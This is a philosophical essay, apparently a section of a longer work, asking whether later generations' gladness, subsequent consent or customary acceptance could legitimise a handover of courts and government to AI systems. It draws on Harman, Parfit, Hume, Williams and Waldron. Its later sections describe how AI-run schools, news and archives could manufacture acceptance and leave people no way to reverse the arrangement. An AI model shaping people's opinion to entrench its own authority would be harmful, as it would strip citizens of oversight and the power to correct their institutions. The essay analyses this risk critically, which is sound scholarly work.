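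Societies also change values on purpose. Kanwal and Tran point to schools that teach fairness and tolerance, and to public health campaigns against smoking. Few people think a child is wronged by learning not to want cigarettes, mainly because smoking causes disease. Doctors can establish that without asking whether she is pleased with her upbringing. Similar evidence about human control might come from comparing how cities with different amounts of it deal with serious failures.

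Later generations' approval of a change isn't enough to show that it was good, since almost any successful change in values will look like progress to those who hold the new ones. A generation raised with AI courts might regard human judges much as we regard trial by combat. It might be partly right, because human judges can be prejudiced, tired or corrupt, and people who grew up with them may excuse these faults too readily. To show that the change was progress, it would need reasons that could have persuaded some of the generation that made the choice, such as records of wrongful convictions that the AI courts had avoided.

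Suffrage and abolition also gave more people the power to object if the change turned out badly. A complete handover to AI would leave fewer people with that power, even if everybody liked it. A partial handover might not reduce it, because a poor tenant who could never afford to sue in a human court would gain a way to contest her landlord's decisions.

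## The deaf child and the teenage mother: being glad later of what was done

A couple's baby son, Stevie, is deaf, and doctors offer him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve so that a deaf person can perceive speech. The parents have deaf friends who are glad they didn't get implants as babies, because deafness shaped their friendships, their interests and the people they became. The parents refuse the surgery because they expect that Stevie will then grow into a deaf man whom they love as he is, and that they will be glad of their decision.

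Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that these parents reason badly, although it is hard to say where they go wrong. Someone who stays home to work on a paper because she knows she will be glad tomorrow that she did seems to reason the same way, and to reason well.

A generation deciding whether to create AI-run courts could reason as the parents do, predicting that its grandchildren will be glad to have the courts and concluding that it should create them. Critics of the handover usually answer that the grandchildren's wants will have adapted. Harman instead accepts that their gladness may be entirely reasonable, but denies that it follows that the courts should be created.

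### From gladness to permission

Harman uses "being glad" to mean preferring what happened to what would have happened otherwise, whether or not one feels cheerful about it. She sets aside cases where the later preference is plainly faulty, such as when a drug makes people ruin their lives and feel pleased about it. But Stevie's parents will know the facts, and loving a grown son as he is isn't unreasonable.

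Their reasoning needs a further premise, which Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this premise, if a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will then be at least as well placed to know the facts and judge their value, she should prefer it now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If she knows that tomorrow, with better evidence, she will reasonably think a bridge unsafe, she should think so today, because a belief should be true and the truth about the bridge is the same on both days. But what it is reasonable for her to prefer depends partly on whom she loves, which changes over time.

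Harman's other main case is a girl of fourteen who is thinking of having a baby. If she has one, she will love the child and be glad she had it. If she waits until her twenties, she will have a different child, love him, and be glad she waited. She can't be right to conclude both that she should have a baby now and that she should wait. Harman thinks it would be a mistake to have one now, because the girl's life will go so much better if she waits. Once the child exists, the mother can admit all this and still reasonably prefer that her child was born, because she loves the child. Before she conceives, there is no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason.

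The choice that would leave someone gladder is not always the better one. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is only just coping. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love that child and couldn't bear the thought of its not existing. If she stopped at four, she would be only mildly glad, as people are of a prudent decision. A later generation might likewise speak very warmly of its way of life, more because it was attached to it than because its institutions worked well.

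Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, and many deaf people reject Harman's assumption that it is worse to be deaf than to hear. Harman needs that assumption for some of her conclusions, but she can reject the parents' inference without it. Even if the parents are right to refuse the implant, the fact that they will be glad later is a poor reason to refuse it.

Howard also thinks parents should ask whether the child will be glad, not only whether they themselves will be. That question is closer to the one a choosing generation faces, but the child's gladness isn't enough to justify the choice either. Howard retells a story by the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on television that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. Even if the father had correctly predicted his son's gratitude, he would have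 been wrong to break his legs.

Howard's diagnosis is that such a father looks at only one future. He should also consider how his son would feel if he left the legs alone. The boy would presumably grow up glad to have sound legs and horrified by the alternative. A choosing generation would likewise have to predict the attitudes of people raised under human control as well as those of people raised under AI. Comparing both futures is better than looking at one, but each group might be equally glad of what it got, as in the invented scores for the handover. The clown's father would then have to consider the pain and the injury. The choosing generation would have to consider how well each kind of court and budget office worked, and whether people could put right what went wrong.

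### Affirming a life and what it depended on

The philosopher R. Jay Wallace reaches a similar view in *The View from Here* (2013), which also begins with a young mother. Blumenthal-Barby explains in *The Impossibility of Regret* that Wallace separates affirming a past decision from thinking it was justified. The mother's attachment to her child makes her unable to regret having the child, even though she thinks the decision was bad.

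Affirming one's own life also makes it hard to regret the events it depended on. If a man's grandparents met in a refugee camp and he affirms his own life, it is hard for him to wish, all things considered, that the war had never happened, but he needn't think that anyone was right to start it. Now suppose the woman who took her landlord to an AI court had a mother who was a court clerk. The mother lost her job to an AI system, moved to another city for work and met the woman's father there. The woman, too, may be glad of the handover because she wouldn't exist without it. Her gladness would then be no evidence of whether the courts had improved.

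Wallace may overstate how completely attachment rules out regret. Harman points out that people also use "regret" to mean recognising that something about an act was bad, without wishing on balance that it had gone otherwise. The woman could regret the handover in that sense and still be glad of it overall. In medicine, researchers use a questionnaire to measure patients' regret about their decisions, and Blumenthal-Barby concludes that a patient who reports no regret may still think the decision was wrong.

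Surveys of a later generation should therefore ask about more than regret. Wallace thinks a person can consistently be glad of her own disability and choose that her children not have it. Similarly, a researcher could ask the woman whether she would advise a country that still has human judges to replace them. Her answer would be better evidence than her gladness about her own city, because her own history isn't tied to that country, though she would still be answering without ever having used a human court.

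L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes a further obstacle. Some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say that life is wonderful and that no human can understand how good it is. But becoming a vampire changed what they value, so a human can't tell from their enthusiasm, even if it is sincere, whether becoming one would be good by the standards she has now.

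Paul suggests that a person facing such a choice can ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like. That may be sensible when the life is her own, but a choosing generation would be using other people's lives to find out. Its descendants would also be in a stranger position than the vampires, who can remember being human.

### When later gladness is good evidence

Harman still treats predicted gladness as a reason to believe that a choice is right. The woman who stays home to work on her paper, for example, will be glad tomorrow because working was the better choice, which is also why she should do it. The exception is when the person knows of something that defeats this reason. Harman's defeaters include misleading evidence, love for somebody the choice affected, and being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

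The best defence of relying on a later generation's approval starts from the fact that the grandchildren will have decades of experience with AI-run courts, while the generation choosing them has only forecasts. Suppose the grandchildren are glad because trials take an afternoon and poor tenants win cases they could never have afforded to bring. Those facts would have been reasons for the handover from the start, and the grandchildren are better placed than anyone to report them. It would be a mistake to ignore their reports just because they also love their lives. If a granddaughter says instead that she can't imagine being the sort of person who would want a human judge, her gladness gives much weaker support, because it comes from one of Harman's defeaters.

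*Paternalism and Evaluative Shift* (Davies 2017) offers another argument for giving weight to later attitudes. It discusses a young person who would accept heavy losses in old age for small gains in youth. People usually object to overriding such a choice on the grounds that she knows her own values best and that interference is disrespectful. Davies replies that these objections are weaker if her values will have changed by the time she suffers the losses. Defenders of a handover could make the same argument about the generation that chooses, since the people who have to live with its decision may not share its love of human control.

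The comparison fails because the two changes in preference have different causes. The young woman will grow old whatever anybody does, so protecting her savings doesn't create her later wish for them. But a handover would help create the preferences that are supposed to justify it. Davies's argument would apply better if people were already losing interest in self-government for unrelated reasons, and the generation making the choice could foresee that its grandchildren would find budget meetings a burden under any institutions.

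### People who would not otherwise exist

The discussion so far has asked how a later person's life would have gone under other institutions. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that for large social choices this question often has no answer. Each person comes from a particular egg and sperm, and if her parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. A policy that changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children will therefore change who is born. Philosophers call the resulting moral difficulty the non-identity problem.

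The effect grows quickly over generations. Suppose half of the first generation born after a handover would have been born anyway. If people pair up at random, only about a quarter of the next generation will have two parents who would have existed without the handover. At most that quarter could have been born without it, since their parents would also have had to meet and conceive at the same moment. The maximum falls to one in 16 in the following generation and one in 256 in the one after that.

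Parfit applied this to a community that uses up its natural resources. People born much later have a lower quality of life than others would have had if the community had conserved those resources, but their lives are still worth living. They can't say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not have existed. Stevie's case differs from that of the teenager's child because he is the same boy with or without the implant, so the choice can be better or worse for him.

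If the handover gave the woman a life worth living, the non-identity problem means she can't complain that the choosing generation left her worse off, because she would not have existed without the handover. For the same reason, the choosing generation can't defend itself by claiming that it gave her a better life than she would have had under human judges. Some philosophers think that bringing a person into existence can benefit her, but then the choosing generation would have deserved the same credit for whoever was born if it had kept human judges.

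Other objections remain. Parfit proposed that if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, even if they are different people, the one with the lower quality of life is worse. On that principle, a handover could be a bad choice without being bad for anyone. Whether it was bad would depend on whether people live less well without human control, which is the question Nussbaum's list was meant to answer.

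People can also have claims that do not depend on being worse off than they would have been. In Gregory Kavka's 1982 example, a couple conceive a child only because a buyer has agreed to take it as a slave. The child would not exist without the agreement, and its life might be worth living, but the couple still wrong it when they hand it over. If people have a right to a say in their government, a later generation could have a similar claim.

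The non-identity problem also covers only decisions made before a person was conceived, so it does not apply to anyone who was alive at the handover, including small children. When the woman is thirty-five, the city can still decide whether to reopen a human court, and she will be the same person either way. Refusing can therefore make her worse off in the ordinary sense. Her strongest complaint may be about what the city does now rather than what her great-grandparents did.

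### Consent after the fact

Perhaps a later generation could consent to the handover in retrospect, as well as being glad of it. Philosophers call this subsequent consent and have discussed it mainly in connection with paternalism. Gerald Dworkin suggested in 1972 that parents who restrict a child are making a "wager" that the child will later see that the restrictions were wise.

Rosemary Carter built this suggestion into a theory in *Justifying Paternalism* (1977). She defines a paternalistic act as coercive interference with someone mainly for the sake of that person's welfare, and bases its justification on actual consent. The person may consent explicitly beforehand, or she may consent afterwards or be disposed to consent if asked or given a relevant piece of information. Carter also requires that the interference itself not cause the later consent. According to *Autonomy and Paternalism*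 (Phipps-Morgan, 2012), this rules out consent obtained by brainwashing the person, distorting her desires or beliefs, or withholding relevant information.

Van De Veer (1979) replied in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* that people keep a right until they give it up, so it is very mysterious how consenting on Friday could remove a right that somebody violated on Monday. In a later book he added that the person might die before she consents, so whether the act was permissible would depend on luck.

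Tziporah Kasachkoff made the objection more concrete. If someone steals my property and I later approve, the theft doesn't become borrowing. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, uses her example to explain that the purpose of consent is to let people control who may do what to them. Consent couldn't serve that purpose if everyone had to wait to see whether the victim later approved. What people give afterwards is more like approval or forgiveness than consent.

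Later approval is even less likely to justify a handover than Kasachkoff's theft, because the people who approve are not the people who lost something. Citizens who opposed the handover still lost control over their courts, and their granddaughter cannot consent on their behalf. She may be able to give up a claim she inherited, as an heir can forgive a debt owed to an estate, but forgiving a debt doesn't mean the debtor was entitled not to pay.

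### Not minding

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, thinks these objections rest on confusing consent with gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. You can be glad he did it and still demand payment for your ruined belongings. Conversely, you can consent to eat at a friend's favourite restaurant while wishing you were going to your own. Chwang takes consenting to mean not minding, in the sense of giving up any demand for compensation, which people can do after an act as well as before it.

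Chwang tries to show that every problem for subsequent consent also affects prior consent. He answers the worry about luck by arguing that bad luck can spoil prior consent too, for instance if somebody deceives a surgeon into thinking that a patient has agreed. If a surgeon may act on a reasonable belief that the patient consented yesterday, someone may also act on a reasonable belief that a person will consent tomorrow. His example of acting on expected consent, borrowed from Mill, is seizing a man who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him.

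This is a good answer to the charge that subsequent consent is incoherent. It works less well against Kasachkoff, because giving up a claim to compensation seems to presuppose that the act created one. The man at the bridge is also an easy case, because he almost certainly already wants to stay alive, and his rescuer relies on that wish as much as on his future thanks.

Under Chwang's definition, a later generation's contentment isn't enough to establish its consent. He notes that having no attitude towards an act differs from not minding it. If the woman has never thought about who ought to run the courts, she hasn't consented to the handover, however satisfied she is. To consent in his sense, she would have to consider the handover and decide that she has no complaint about it. She might do that even if she still thinks human courts were better, or refuse to even if she is delighted with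 the AI ones.

### Consent that the act produced

If she considers the handover and finds that she doesn't mind, the main obstacle to counting her consent is Carter's exclusion of consent that the act itself caused. AI-run schools taught her what courts are for, and she judges courts by her experience of AI-run ones. Taken strictly, Carter's rule would disqualify the consent of nearly everyone born after a handover. The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a comparable rule for political power, the critical theory principle, which says that people's acceptance of a power doesn't justify it if the power produced that acceptance.

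Carter's rule excludes too much if taken that strictly. A child who resists learning to read will probably be grateful at twenty, partly because the lessons made her someone who enjoys books. Few people would say that her approval counts for nothing. Chwang discusses a harder pair of cases, in which cult members raise their children to accept the cult's restrictions and ordinary parents raise theirs to accept ordinary ones. When someone brainwashes an adult, we can give more weight to what she thought beforehand, but these children have no earlier opinion to consult. Chwang answers that consent fails when its cause bypasses a person's rational faculties, but he leaves others to work out which causes do so.

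The narrower reading of Carter's exclusion, which covers brainwashing, distortion and withheld information, is easier to apply. It resembles Colburn's test of whether a person would still want something after learning where the want came from. A school could pass by teaching the history of the old courts honestly. But if AI systems write the lessons and keep the archives, people might have no independent way to check whether their school had done so.

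Immigrants could provide a partial check. Suppose 80% of people born in an AI-run city approve of its courts, and so do 75% of those who arrived as adults from countries with human judges. The handover did not form the immigrants' original standards, so Carter's exclusion largely doesn't apply to their approval. If only 30% of the immigrants approved, we would have reason to suspect that upbringing accounted for much of the natives' support. The comparison would be rough, because people who choose to move to an AI-run city probably like the idea already, and those fleeing corrupt judges would be especially likely to approve of the AI courts.

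### Consent one knows will come

An example in *Fickle consent* (Dougherty, 2013) suggests that later approval would not be enough to justify a generation's choice, even if that generation were certain that the approval would come and that no trickery would produce it. Alfred has long wanted an earring and makes an appointment to have his ear pierced. That morning he loses his nerve and cancels, as he always does at the crucial moment. His friend knows that Alfred will later say it would have been fine to go ahead, but it would still be wrong to pierce his ear.

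Dougherty is mainly explaining why Alfred's refusal today outweighs his agreement last week, and he doesn't assume that future consent exists. He appeals to the benefits of a general rule that lets people withdraw their consent. Under such a rule, they can act on new evidence and on changes in what they value, and a mistaken yes does less damage. Present refusal is also easier to verify than past agreement, since one can ask the person. Dougherty adds that a rule giving force to future consent would be hard to use, because the future is hard to predict. Phipps-Morgan argues similarly against Carter that a person can tell others what she wants now, whereas they can only forecast her later approval.

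This counts against a government that overrides living opponents of a handover on the grounds that they will later approve of it, but it doesn't show that every opponent has a veto. Majorities regularly impose city budgets on people who object, though nobody may impose earrings on them. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, argues that consent to the use of one's body is always revocable because it exists partly to protect bodily integrity, and that different norms probably govern property. Consent to institutions may likewise need its own rules.

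Alfred can refuse, but people who don't yet exist can neither agree nor refuse, and Gunderson concludes that it is confused to condemn an act because they haven't consented to it. Parents choose which country to live in without asking their unborn descendants, and nobody would leave a future child with a devastating genetic disease because the child couldn't agree to the cure. So we can't object to a handover because later generations haven't consented to it, or justify it because we expect them to approve. Gunderson thinks we should ask instead whether our choices leave later people able to reason about what is right and act on their conclusions, whatever they turn out to want.

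Once the woman is an adult, she can consent to the courts as they are now. This is ordinary present consent and needs no theory of retrospection. On Dougherty's account, much of the value of giving consent comes from being able to withdraw it. If her city has no other court and the council cannot create one, an AI judge will hear her next case even if she changes her mind about AI judges.

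## Usurpers whose heirs became lawful kings: whether time can legitimize rule

In about 1552 Étienne de La Boétie, later a French judge, wrote the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* to ask why a million people obey one man who has no strength except what they lend him. His first answer is custom. Conquered people obey because they must, but their descendants obey without regret because, he writes, "one never pines for what he has never known."

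He illustrates this with a story about Lycurgus, the lawgiver of Sparta, who raised two dogs from the same litter, one in the kitchen and the other in the fields, to the sound of the hunting horn. He then stood them in the marketplace with a bowl of soup and a hare between them. The dog raised in the kitchen ran to the soup, and the other ran to the hare.

La Boétie also mentions Homer's Cimmerians, and imagines people born during a six-month night who would not want sunlight unless told about it. He doesn't discuss how this example differs from that of the dogs. The people born in the dark lack information, like the fishers who thought sharks were naturally rare, whereas the kitchen dog can see the hare and still prefers soup. The story of the dogs doesn't establish which one had the better life.

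La Boétie is certain that subjection is bad, so he pities people born into it and doesn't take their contentment as approval. He also thinks custom never wins over everyone. Even a careless heir, he remarks, sometimes checks his father's account books to see whether anyone has cheated him. Similarly, a few people, usually those who read, keep comparing the present with what their ancestors had. Tyrants make these people harmless by restricting books and keeping them from finding one another.

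La Boétie's remedy is to stop cooperating. The tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and his subjects supply the rest, so he will fall if they withdraw their support. Kulveit and colleagues call this leverage implicit control. La Boétie's subjects need only want their freedom to get it, but people under AI-run institutions could want it just as much and find that refusing to work changed nothing.

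### How force becomes authority

In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume argues that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation. His contemporaries often cited the Revolution of 1688, which put William of Orange on the English throne, as a case of government by consent. Hume replies that a majority of seven hundred people decided the matter for nearly ten million.

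People obey a new ruler mostly out of fear. After a few generations they consent willingly because they believe his family already has a right to the throne. They don't think their consent creates that right. If the woman who took her landlord to an AI court tells a researcher that she accepts its authority, she may likewise be reporting a belief that the court already has authority, rather than giving it any.

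Hume also denies that people consent to a government just by staying in the country. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language can't really leave. Hume compares him to a man who was carried aboard a ship in his sleep and can only get off by jumping into the ocean and drowning. Staying aboard doesn't mean the man consents to the captain's rule.

In *Of the objects of allegiance* (1740), a chapter of his *Treatise*, Hume separates the reason for obeying any government at all from the reason for obeying a particular one. He argues that we should obey a government because we can't have peace and order without one. Custom mostly determines which one we should obey, much as everyone benefits from settled rules of property even if the particular rules are arbitrary.

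Custom legitimizes some claims faster than others. People soon accept that a man owns a horse, but a century is hardly long enough to remove every doubt about a new government. They accept additional powers taken by an established ruler much sooner. The kings of France had been absolute for only about two reigns when Hume wrote, yet the French already thought it absurd to talk of their liberties. People would likewise accept a gradual handover to AI sooner than a wholly new government, since each step would add something to a government they already accepted. Hume thinks that if a legislature replaced the whole constitution at once, few subjects would feel bound by the change unless the public clearly benefited.

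### Caesar, Sulla and Marius

Hume also observes that princes often seem to "acquire a right from their successors". Marius and Sulla each seized Rome by force a generation before Julius Caesar did. Hume thinks their titles were the same as his, yet people call them tyrants and usurpers and call Caesar the first emperor, because Caesar's heirs kept the throne. Similarly, Hugh Capet, who took the French crown in 987, seems a more lawful ruler than Oliver Cromwell because Capet's descendants still reigned in Hume's day.

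Hume gives a psychological explanation: we credit the reigning king with a right to rule, and our imagination then extends that right back to the ancestor who founded the dynasty. This is a form of retroactive legitimation, the claim that later acceptance makes an earlier seizure of power rightful. Hume admits that this thinking may look unreasonable at first sight, and as a judgment of Caesar it is. If Caesar had no better right to rule than Sulla when he marched on Rome, his heirs could not have changed that decades later.

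The claim about the present king is much more plausible. Hume says that power founded on injustice and violence "becomes in time legal and obligatory", and his argument is practical. Few governments would seem legitimate if judged by their origins, and trying to correct them all would mean endless war. Most land would also turn out to have been stolen at some point, if anyone could trace its ownership far enough.

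He also thought that asking each generation to choose its own government wouldn't work. If people were like silkworms or butterflies, with one generation gone before the next appeared, each generation could agree on its own constitution. But people are born and die every hour, so newcomers have to fit into the institutions they find.

This is a good argument against requiring everyone's consent before a government may govern, but a weaker one against giving people regular chances to change their institutions. Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years. That would probably be too disruptive, but elections and amendment procedures partly serve the same purpose, and they work even though generations overlap.

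Hume thinks the duty to obey even an established government ends when it no longer serves its people's advantage and security, and that tyranny justifies resistance. He also thinks that where a constitution divides power between a king and the people, the people must be entitled to defend their share, because it is absurd to suppose "a right without a remedy". The constitution of the woman's city gives her a vote on the budget. If she and her neighbours have no means of making that vote count, then by Hume's principle they seem to lack something the constitution promised them.

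A further difficulty is that Hume says general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions. That standard may have been safe enough when kings had limited means of forming opinion. The house of Lancaster held the English throne for about sixty years, yet its rivals' supporters kept multiplying. A government whose AI systems taught the children and wrote the news could do far more to produce the general opinion by which people judged it.

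### Acceptance that a power has produced

Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, starts from the premise that power doesn't justify itself. A state that claims authority over people, and tells them it would be wrong to resist, owes each of them a justification that makes sense to them. Under his critical theory principle, their acceptance of that justification doesn't count if the state's own coercive power produced it.

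Williams calls the principle sound but concedes that it is hard to decide what "produced by" means. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac 2022) quotes at length a more personal version from his earlier book, *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). In this version, if a woman learns that she accepts a moral claim only because someone's power led her to, she has no reason to go on accepting it. This resembles Colburn's test for covert influence, except that it applies to beliefs about what is right and is specifically about power.

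The word "solely" matters. The woman may accept the AI court partly because her school told her to and partly because the court settled her dispute in an afternoon and gave reasons she could follow. If she learned that the lessons were propaganda, she would still have the second reason. A sensible use of the principle would discount only the part of her acceptance that depends on the lessons.

The parts are hard to separate if the same school also taught her what a good legal reason looks like. Williams imagines people in this position asking whether they can assess their instructors' authority without relying on the instructors' word. She could if she were able to show the judgment to a foreign lawyer or read what critics of the court had written about similar cases.

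### Whether democratic schools fail too

Democracies also require children to attend school, where they learn that elections are the right way to choose a government. Aytac treats indoctrination through compulsory schooling as a standard violation of the principle, and points out that it depends on ordinary coercion, since the state can threaten to take children away from parents who keep them at home. If every lesson taught under such a law counted as indoctrination, no democracy could claim the support of its citizens.

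*Ideology Critique without Morality* (Aytac and Rossi, 2023) offers a way to tell teaching from indoctrination. A mathematics teacher has power over her pupils, but she can show them why Pythagoras's theorem is true, after which they no longer need to trust her. The theorem also has nothing to do with whether she should be in charge.

Their answer works for mathematics but much less well for civics. A lesson on why the government deserves obedience is directly about who should be in charge, and pupils have no proof to check. Such lessons are tolerable in a democracy mostly because pupils also hear their parents complain about the government, read newspapers that attack it, and grow up to vote against the party that approved the syllabus. Where the state has silenced those other voices, the same lesson would fail Williams's test even if every word of it were true. An AI-run school could pass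 the same test, provided its pupils heard from people and institutions that did not depend on the school.

### The argument among realists

Williams belongs to a school of political realists, who deny that political theory is just moral philosophy applied to governments. Aytac and Rossi go further and try to criticise power without moral premises. They imagine a patriarchal society in which everyone believes that "father has everyone's best interests at heart", and the belief persists because fathers teach it. In their view, we can object to this without first showing that patriarchy is unjust, because the fathers are judges in their own case, like a scholar who referees her own manuscript. Psychologists have found that people tend to assess evidence in ways that suit their own group, and a group with power can spread its conclusions and shield them from challenge.

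Magaña (2025) reports that a growing number of philosophers take this approach. It applies to AI-run institutions too, because independence would be important even if nobody had a motive to mislead. An AI court need not want to stay in power, although the company that supplies it may well want it to. But if one AI model writes the judgments, the law textbooks and the news reports about the court, a blind spot in the model could appear in all three, and people who compared them would find that they agreed.

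In his earlier article, Aytac doubted that the principle belongs in a theory of legitimate government at all. He describes a ruler who wins over one group of citizens by discriminating against another. The favoured group accepts his rule because it comes to identify with him, so his power has produced its acceptance without coercion. Aytac concludes that the principle catches cases of bias that aren't cases of domination. He proposes discounting acceptance only if the power that produced it is also exercised, directly or indirectly, over the people who accept the rule. This revision would make little difference for a later generation, because all its members would be subject to the courts and schools that shaped their views.

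Sleat (2025) gives the sharpest reply in *Against realist ideology critique*. A belief that serves the powerful may be suspicious, but it can still be true and well grounded. When we say that a mother is deceiving herself about her son's drug use, we mean both that she has a motive and that the evidence is against her. Sleat argues that critics of a ruling group must similarly show that its beliefs are wrong, which they can hardly do in politics without making the value judgements they hoped to avoid. He adds that every hierarchy has an official justification that suits whoever is at the top, so no hierarchy could pass the critics' test.

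Ulrich (2025) raises a different objection in *Ideology and suffering*, that critics who leave morality out have trouble explaining why they took an interest in self-justifying power. This is a problem where people are content. Aytac and Rossi's method could show that a later generation's approval of its courts was unreliable, but it wouldn't explain why that generation should care.

Sleat's objection is weaker if we treat Williams's principle as a rule about evidence. If a government has manufactured its subjects' acceptance, that acceptance should not count as evidence for or against its legitimacy. Aytac and Rossi allow that a power may have an independent justification. An AI court that failed Williams's test could still deserve obedience because it kept the peace and decided cases fairly. Its defenders would have to show this from its record, not from a survey in which 90% of residents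 approved of it.

### A drought at the water hole

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron shows in *Superseding Historic Injustice* (1992) how an arrangement that began in injustice can become just. In his example, several groups live on a savanna, each with its own water hole. One group unjustly forces its way in to share a neighbour's, although it has enough water at home. Then a drought dries up every water hole except the shared one. The intruders are now entitled to drink there, because no group may keep the only remaining water to itself.

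Waldron calls this the supersession of an injustice. The intruders' presence is no longer wrong, but the intrusion was wrong and remains so. The passage of time does not cause this change, since a drought the next day would have had the same effect as one a century later. This separates two claims that Hume conflates in his remark about Caesar: that the present ruler is now entitled to govern, and that the founder was entitled to seize power.

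Suppose a city council replaced its judges with AI systems after voters had rejected the plan in a referendum. Forty years later, the AI court settles 40,000 disputes a year and nobody in the city is trained to hear them. Closing it tomorrow would leave tenants with no protection from their landlords, so residents have a good reason to obey its rulings. The council still had no right to ignore the referendum. Conversely, a court that voters approved after a long and honest debate could lose its authority by becoming corrupt.

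Nobody caused the drought on the savanna, but the city has no human judges because the council got rid of them. The city's situation is more like one in which the intruders poisoned the other water holes. Their children would still have to drink somewhere, and it would be cruel to turn them away for what their parents did. But the intruders could hardly use the shortage to justify leaving the other water holes poisoned. By the same reasoning, a court that owes its authority to the lack of an alternative has no right to prevent one from developing, and the city has some duty to train judges again.

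Waldron's intruders also gain only a right to share the water, and they may not drive the original group away. The AI court's claim to decide cases while nobody else can is similarly limited and would weaken as human judges became available.

Whether the handover was right still matters, because other countries may still be deciding whether to replace their own judges. If people in the first city conclude from its good courts that the council was right to ignore the vote, they may advise a neighbouring council to do the same, and a reckless decision that happened to turn out well would become a precedent. Williams thinks we have little reason to pass moral judgement on distant societies, since nothing we do can affect them, but judging this handover could affect what those countries decide.

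### What would make acceptance count

A later generation's acceptance could add to the authority of its institutions if people were in a position to refuse. They would need to know what the alternatives were like, and the example of the Beijing students suggests that a textbook paragraph isn't enough. A few working human courts, or long visits to a country that had kept them, would teach them more.

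They would also need information from outside the ruling system, such as foreign newspapers and archives that no AI-run institution could alter. Williams expects outside information to expose the myths some regimes depend on. Those regimes must then use open force, which people can recognize as coercion. He defends free speech on similar grounds, because without it nobody can find out what a government is doing. He also warns that modern communications can produce so much rubbish that people can't hear serious criticism. A city could therefore leave every archive open and still fail this condition if AI-made entertainment took up nearly all of its residents' attention.

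Finally, they would need a workable way to reverse the arrangement, or they would be in the position of Hume's passenger. A constitutional clause allowing the city to bring back human judges is of little use if there are none. Suppose the city needs 100 judges, and each judge can train two more every four years. If it has kept 20 judges, it will have 60 after four years and 180 after eight. If it has kept only four, it will take twelve years to pass 100, even if nobody retires, and a majority in favour of human courts would have to hold together throughout. With no judges left, the city would have to borrow some from abroad.

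If residents had all this and voted to keep the AI court, their acceptance would be hard to dismiss. It would be present consent, which they could withdraw, so it would avoid the objections to subsequent consent.

### Few existing states would pass

Most people today are in much the same position as Hume's peasant. They were born into a state they didn't choose, got the schooling it required, and couldn't easily move to another. Aytac and Rossi accept that their test might well condemn the beliefs that support many states, corporations and families, and they consider this a strength, though Hume would have taken it as a sign that the test was flawed.

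Hume objected mainly to enquiries into how governments began, and the conditions above don't depend on a government's origins. A state founded by conquest can meet them by allowing a free press and holding elections that change who governs. A state can also meet them only partly. Amending the United States Constitution is very hard because three quarters of the states must agree, but Americans can replace their president every four years. Williams thinks legitimacy itself comes in degrees, so a state that partly meets the conditions can claim that its citizens' acceptance supports it to some extent.

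There is also a reason to apply the conditions more strictly to AI-run institutions than to human ones. East Germans had no free elections and a heavily censored press, so their acceptance of the state before 1989 counted for little. But the state needed people to run its offices and guard its borders, and it collapsed soon after large numbers of them stopped cooperating. La Boétie's remedy was available to them even though their constitution offered no other. Where AI systems do that work, people who change their minds would have only the remedies that somebody had deliberately maintained.
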